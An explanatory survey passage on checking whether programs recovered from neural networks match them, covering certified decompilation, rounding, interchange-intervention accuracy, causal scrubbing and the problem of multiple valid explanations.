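*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a decompiler with a much stronger guarantee for programs compiled by CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof of correctness. That proof required mathematical definitions of what a program does in C, in assembly code and in the languages between them. DeCompCert uses the same definitions to decompile programs.

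The decompiler works backwards through nine of the compiler's stages. At some stages, a procedure proved correct reconstructs the higher-level code directly. At others, ordinary analysis tools, which aren't proved correct, generate a candidate, and a small proved checker accepts or rejects it. One checker compiles the candidate again and accepts it only if the result exactly matches the code the decompiler started from. A bad candidate can waste time but can't lead to a wrong result, because the decompiler produces no certified program if the search fails.

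The theorem states that every well-defined behavior of the recovered C program matches a behavior of the assembly code. If the recovered program is safe, meaning it never does anything that C leaves undefined, the two behave identically. The theorem starts from a structured form of the assembly code, so users still have to trust the step that parses the assembly text into that form.

When Priya and colleagues supplied the exact types of each function's inputs and outputs, DeCompCert recovered all 3,173 eligible units of code. Without those types, the best combination of methods recovered 2,606 of 3,164 (82.4%). The remaining 558 failed, whereas an ordinary decompiler might have returned plausible but wrong code.

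Tracr could support something similar for compiled networks, because RASP programs and transformer weights both have definite meanings and the compiler translates one into the other. Trained networks are not produced by such a compiler, so there is no compilation stage to reverse.

Separating suggestion from checking could still be useful, because nobody would have to trust a language model's reading of a network's weights. The model could suggest a program from the weights, and a solver or a test of every input in a small domain could then accept or reject it. But this would certify no programs for networks too large for either check.

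### The function that a network computes

A proof of equivalence also needs an exact definition of N(x). The equations of a network describe arithmetic with real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after almost every step. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,
1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

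The order of addition doesn't change a sum in ordinary algebra, but it can on a computer. Graphics processors may add terms in different orders, so one set of weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Testing every input therefore proves agreement only for the arithmetic used in that test.

Checkers for ordinary software have the same difficulty. Faultless can treat a computer's decimal numbers as exact real numbers, which simplifies its proofs but ignores rounding. Hu and colleagues use a solver that models rounding because about a fifth of their functions contain decimal arithmetic. When code mixes this arithmetic with operations on individual bits, their system may fall back on a different solver, which can run out of time.

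Rounding often makes no difference if only the highest-scoring answer counts. If a proof shows that rounding changes each of the network's scores by at most ε, an answer that leads by more than 2ε in exact arithmetic remains the best after rounding, because at worst its score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε. In the example with "yes" and "no" regions, the new value of h is always at least 0.037 away from the edge of its region, and rounding errors are smaller than a millionth, so a proof with real numbers also holds for the network on a computer.

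The written networks whose decisions changed under less precise arithmetic lacked that margin on some inputs, so a proof about them has to use the arithmetic of one specific machine.

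## Same outputs by different computations

A proof that a program and a network give the same output for every input in a domain doesn't show that they compute that output in the same way.

Two different programs can decide whether a list of n numbers, each from 1 to n, is a permutation, meaning that it contains every number from 1 to n exactly once. One sorts the list and checks whether the result is 1, 2, ..., n. The other replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks that no count repeats. The table shows both programs for n = 3.

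| List | After sorting | Sorting program | Counts of smaller numbers | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | 2, 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | no | 0, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | no | 0, 1, 2 | yes |

The counting program works because three different numbers from 1 to 3 must be 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The two programs agree on all 27 lists in the domain, so comparing outputs on those lists cannot show whether a network sorts or counts. The programs disagree on the list 1, 2, 5, which is outside the domain.

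Decompiler users seldom need evidence beyond matching behavior, because bytecode already lists a program's steps in order and the recovered Java usually follows the original procedure. A neural network's steps are unlabelled multiplications, so a claim about its procedure needs separate evidence. That evidence is fairly easy to collect, because a researcher can overwrite any internal number partway through a run and let the network continue.

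### Swapping a value on both sides

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use this to score how well a program describes a network's internal steps:

1. Choose a variable V in the program and the part of the network that supposedly stores it.
2. Run both on a source input s, and record the value of V and the numbers in that part of the network.
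3. Run both on a base input b, but overwrite V and the matching part of the network with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Let P_V(b, s) be the program's output after the swap and N_V(b, s) the network's. The interchange-intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ [ P_V(b, s) = N_V(b, s) ],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of inputs b and s in the set X, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The score includes an ordinary comparison of outputs, since swapping an input's own value into itself changes nothing. On large domains, researchers sample pairs at random. What counts as agreement depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026) notes in its version of the definition.

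Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example, a network that should return true only if its inputs x and y are both 1. It has two units, A and B:

A = 0.45x + 0.05y
B = 0.05x + 0.50y

The network returns true if A + B − 1 is above zero.

| x, y | A | B | A + B − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.45 − 0.05 = −0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
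| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed program stores x in one variable and y in another, and returns "x and y". The researchers pair x with A and y with B.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping x makes the program combine x = 1 from the source with y = 1 from the base, so it returns true. The network combines A = 0.45 from the source with B = 0.50 from the base. The total is −0.05, so the network returns false. Its total normally gets above zero only because each unit also adds 0.05 for the other unit's input, and the swap removes those contributions.

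Swapping each of two variables across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network's output differs from the program's in six, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. After one training step that rewarded the network for matching the program under a swap, the accuracy rose to 100%, while the outputs on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

This swap puts the network in a state that no input produces, so it is fair to ask why its output there matters. But a swap that only recreates states that inputs already produce adds nothing to ordinary testing. For example, overwriting a recurrent network's whole hidden state halfway through a list has the same effect as feeding the network the start of the source list followed by the end of the base list. For a network that adds binary numbers, swapping the carry in this way only tests another addition.

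### Variables spread over several units

The score also depends on where the researcher looks for each variable. In the two-unit network, x can be calculated from A and B together:

x = (0.50A − 0.05B) / 0.2225

A similar formula gives y. If a researcher swaps this combination instead of unit A, the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0) give x = 1 and y = 1. These values correspond to A = 0.50 and B = 0.55, and the network then returns true, as the program does. All 32 tests succeed, so the same network and program score 81.25% or 100% depending on how the researcher pairs them.

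Larger networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers usually have to search for the combination of units that represents it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the accuracy formula to this case. Training learns a rotation of the network's hidden numbers, and the swap replaces some of the rotated coordinates, then undoes the rotation. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, defines when a model with few variables correctly describes a more detailed one under interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) as a foundation for research on how networks work internally.

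### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a complete explanation of a network by making many replacements at once. Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and someone proposes that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part C doesn't matter. If this is right, then when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's value can be replaced with its value from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's value can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the explanation permits, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

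These swaps should leave the answers unchanged if the explanation is right. Interchange interventions can also change the answer, in which case the program has to predict the new one.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that detects balanced brackets. Their explanation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. They scored the explanation on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. It scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head, and 72% when it did so for all three. The explanation was therefore partly right, but each added detail revealed something missing or wrong.

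The 72% score is hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote in a comment that he was confused about what such scores mean. He suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with a separate task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. For a recovered program, the equivalent test would be whether it predicts the network's mistakes.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. For lists of three numbers from 1 to 3, "has no repeats" and "sorts to 1, 2, 3" are true of exactly the same lists. An explanation that assigns the wrong property to part of a network therefore permits the same replacements and gets the same score as one that assigns the right property. To tell sorting from counting, a tester has to examine earlier steps, where the two programs store different values.

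### Comparing two networks without a stated program

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study whether two networks use the same procedure without first identifying it. They wrote six RASP solutions to permutation detection on lists of ten numbers. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats.

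The researchers turned each solution into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it. The variants had two to six layers and were trained to match the original transformer under swaps, so they should have kept its procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's hidden numbers into the other's. They then check whether a network is closer to a variant of itself than to the other network. If both networks use the same procedure, each should be closer about half the time. Let p be the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. The similarity score, which they call congruity, is

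1 − |2p − 1|.

It is 1 if p is one half, and 0 if the network's own variant always wins.

Networks built from the same solution had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. If the network's own variant was the closer one more often than not, these averages mean it was closer about 79% of the time within the sorting group and 99.5% of the time between the groups. The measure therefore separated sorting from counting almost perfectly and also detected a partial resemblance among the four sorting solutions.

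The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The variants had been trained to share their original's internal structure. Networks trained only on correct answers might not share it. The variants' outputs also weren't identical, since two networks that are each 96% accurate can disagree on up to 8% of inputs.

Sun and Toneva also compared ordinary language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different internal parts for this task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

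A high score can't show that a recovered program is correct, because the method only compares networks with each other. To test the program, someone could compile it into a network with Tracr, train variants of that network, and compare them with the original. A high score would then be evidence for the program, though compiled and trained networks may organize their hidden activations differently even when they follow the same steps.

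The comparison also needs a fixed level of detail. A description as coarse as "read the list and return the answer" fits sorting and counting equally well. Sun and Toneva prove that without a limit on coarseness, any two networks with the same outputs share a description. We therefore have to state which intermediate steps matter before we can determine whether two networks "do the same thing".

### Several explanations for one network

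Even at a fixed level of detail, a network may fit several programs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including these two:

(a or b) and not (a and b)
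(a and not b) or (b and not a)

For the inputs 1 and 0, the intermediate results are "true, false" in both formulas. For 1 and 1, they are "true, true" in the upper formula and "false, false" in the lower one. A swap test can in principle distinguish the formulas because they store different values.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly after everything else has been removed. They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, about 536 ways to read each one as a sequence of logical steps. In the other, they started from two candidate programs and looked for places in the network where each passed every swap test. They found 159 matches between a program and a place in the network, with some for each program. Together, the searches produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with each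 other.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations based on circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for those based on candidate programs. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing.

In these experiments, a perfect interchange-intervention accuracy of 1 didn't rule out a rival program with the same score. This is a serious problem for anyone claiming that a recovered program is *the* program a network runs.

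The problem may be smaller for richer tasks. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

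Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Several may be equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require a reason for every part an explanation leaves out. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying quantities but the same predictions.

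That reply is weaker if the rival explanations make different predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes an experiment that varied seven choices researchers have to make when looking for circuits. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so choosing between them wasn't just a matter of preference.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The two-unit network passed every swap test once the researcher could combine its units. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly mild assumptions that any program for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task, if the combinations can be arbitrarily complicated.

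If the network's hidden numbers are different for every input, they still contain all the information about that input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the inputs used in a swap, compute the answer that the program would give, and set the hidden numbers so that the network returns it. Because the mapping itself computes the program's answer, the test shows nothing about the network.

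This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random, untrained weights on a task like the one about John and Mary. With a complicated mapping, the models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for a program they couldn't have learned.

The researchers note that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a mapping learned from some inputs will work on others. When they trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard. Linear mappings were also more informative, since their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

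*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a philosophical reply by defining a network as implementing a program only relative to a suitable class of mappings, such as linear ones. In one of its examples, a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. Researchers couldn't match the program's variables to separate groups of units, but rotating the network's activation space was enough to find a mapping.

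Restricting the mappings to linear ones makes the test harder to pass, but researchers disagree about whether networks store everything linearly. Some small recurrent networks clearly don't, so a linear test could reject a correct program for one of them.

A linear mapping can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no connections to anything later in the model, so it can't affect the output. A linear mapping can still make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

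In an invented version with two numbers, g is 3 for a woman and −3 for a man, and m is −1 for any singular subject. The model ignores g and writes "are" if m is above zero and "is" otherwise. Suppose a researcher treats g + m as the variable to swap and leaves g − m unchanged.

| Sentence | g | m | g + m | g − m | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, about a man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| Source, about a woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
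| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap carries information about gender into m, where it changes the verb. A program that writes "are" for women and "is" for men predicts this change correctly, although the model never used gender to choose a verb.

This crude example wouldn't get a perfect score, because if both sentences are about women, the swap changes nothing and the model still writes "is", where the program writes "are". The program is right for three of the four combinations of gender, or 75%. But Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a correct description must pass the swap test, but that passing isn't enough to show it is correct.

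### When the procedure matters

Matching outputs are enough if the goal is to replace a network with a program on a fixed domain. If the input will always be a list of three numbers from 1 to 3, replacing a network that sorts with a program that counts can't cause an error. The swap tests would add work and might reject a good replacement.

The network's procedure matters when the inputs change. A user who believes that the permutation network counts would expect it to accept 1, 2, 5, while one who believes that it sorts would expect it to reject the list. The two programs have identical test results, so only evidence about the network's internal steps could favor one prediction. Even that evidence might not be enough, because the network has never received a 5 and may do something that neither program predicts.

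Some experiments suggest that a network's procedure is connected to its behavior on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues trained networks to match a program's intermediate values under swaps. In one task, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the others to report. The researchers tested the networks on inputs that differed systematically from the training examples. Training with swaps gave better results than training the networks to predict the program's intermediate values as extra tasks, or giving them extra examples generated from the program. It also gave better results in a navigation task and a language task.

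This is fairly good evidence that a network with the right internal structure handles new inputs better. It is only indirect evidence about recovered programs, because the researchers chose the program in advance and trained the networks to follow it.

Huang and colleagues instead tried to recover programs from trained networks. Their results bear on a conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. They succeeded with networks that could handle longer inputs and generally failed with the rest, which fits the idea that good generalization comes from a simple procedure.

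A few weaker networks matched a program only on short inputs. Pruning by intervention had built those programs from the networks' own parts, but the programs probably describe the networks badly on long inputs. Swaps between short inputs may never reveal what a network does with long ones.

Two networks with identical outputs can have different weights, so further training on the same new examples may change them in different ways. Knowing the procedure might help predict those changes, but neither of these studies tested that.

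A more direct experiment would start with several programs that match a network's outputs perfectly on its training domain. Researchers would score each program with swaps inside that domain, then compare its predictions with the network's answers on longer or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. They could repeat the comparison after training the network a little more. If the programs with higher swap scores also predicted the network's answers better, the swap test would be worth the extra work for anyone who plans to rely on a recovered program outside the tested domain.
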